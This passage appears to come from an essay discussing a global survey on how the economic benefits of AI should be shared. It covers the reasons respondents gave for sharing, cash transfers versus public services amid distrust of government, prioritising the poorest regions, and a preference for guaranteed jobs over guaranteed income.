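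When asked why society should share the benefits of AI, 46 percent of respondents chose AI's reliance on shared human knowledge. Another 32 percent chose compensation for lost jobs, and only 13 percent chose what companies owe people for using their data. Thorbecke's argument about data, which may be the best one against the developers, was the least popular of the three. In Europe slightly more people chose lost jobs than shared knowledge, and in the Middle East and North Africa half chose lost jobs. The question was worded on the assumption that society should share the benefits, so the answers don't show how many people disagree.

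The answers about how to share them look contradictory at first:

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would you want for your community if AI automated many jobs? | Free public services, 57% | Cash, 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver its help? | Cash sent straight to people, 67% | Government grants or better public services, 9% |

The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. Fifty-six percent distrusted their government, and the most common worry about a global fund was corruption. This is plausible, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the first question was about what a community needs and the second was about what a distant fund could do well. Someone might want a free hospital and still think a global fund would run it badly.

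Participants also preferred to help the needy first. If money was short, 55 percent would give more to fewer people instead of giving less to more people, and 64 percent would begin in the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused the poverty there. These preferences are closer to Yelizarova's plan than to an equal payment for every American or Korean. They were also easy to state in a survey, because none of the participants had to vote for a tax on companies in their own country to pay people in another one.

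Fifty-two percent of respondents preferred a society that guarantees everyone a job, while 39 percent preferred one that guarantees an income. Many said that work gives people purpose and company, which no dividend would replace. But only 27 percent thought their own job was a good one, so they seem to have been defending work in general more than their own jobs.
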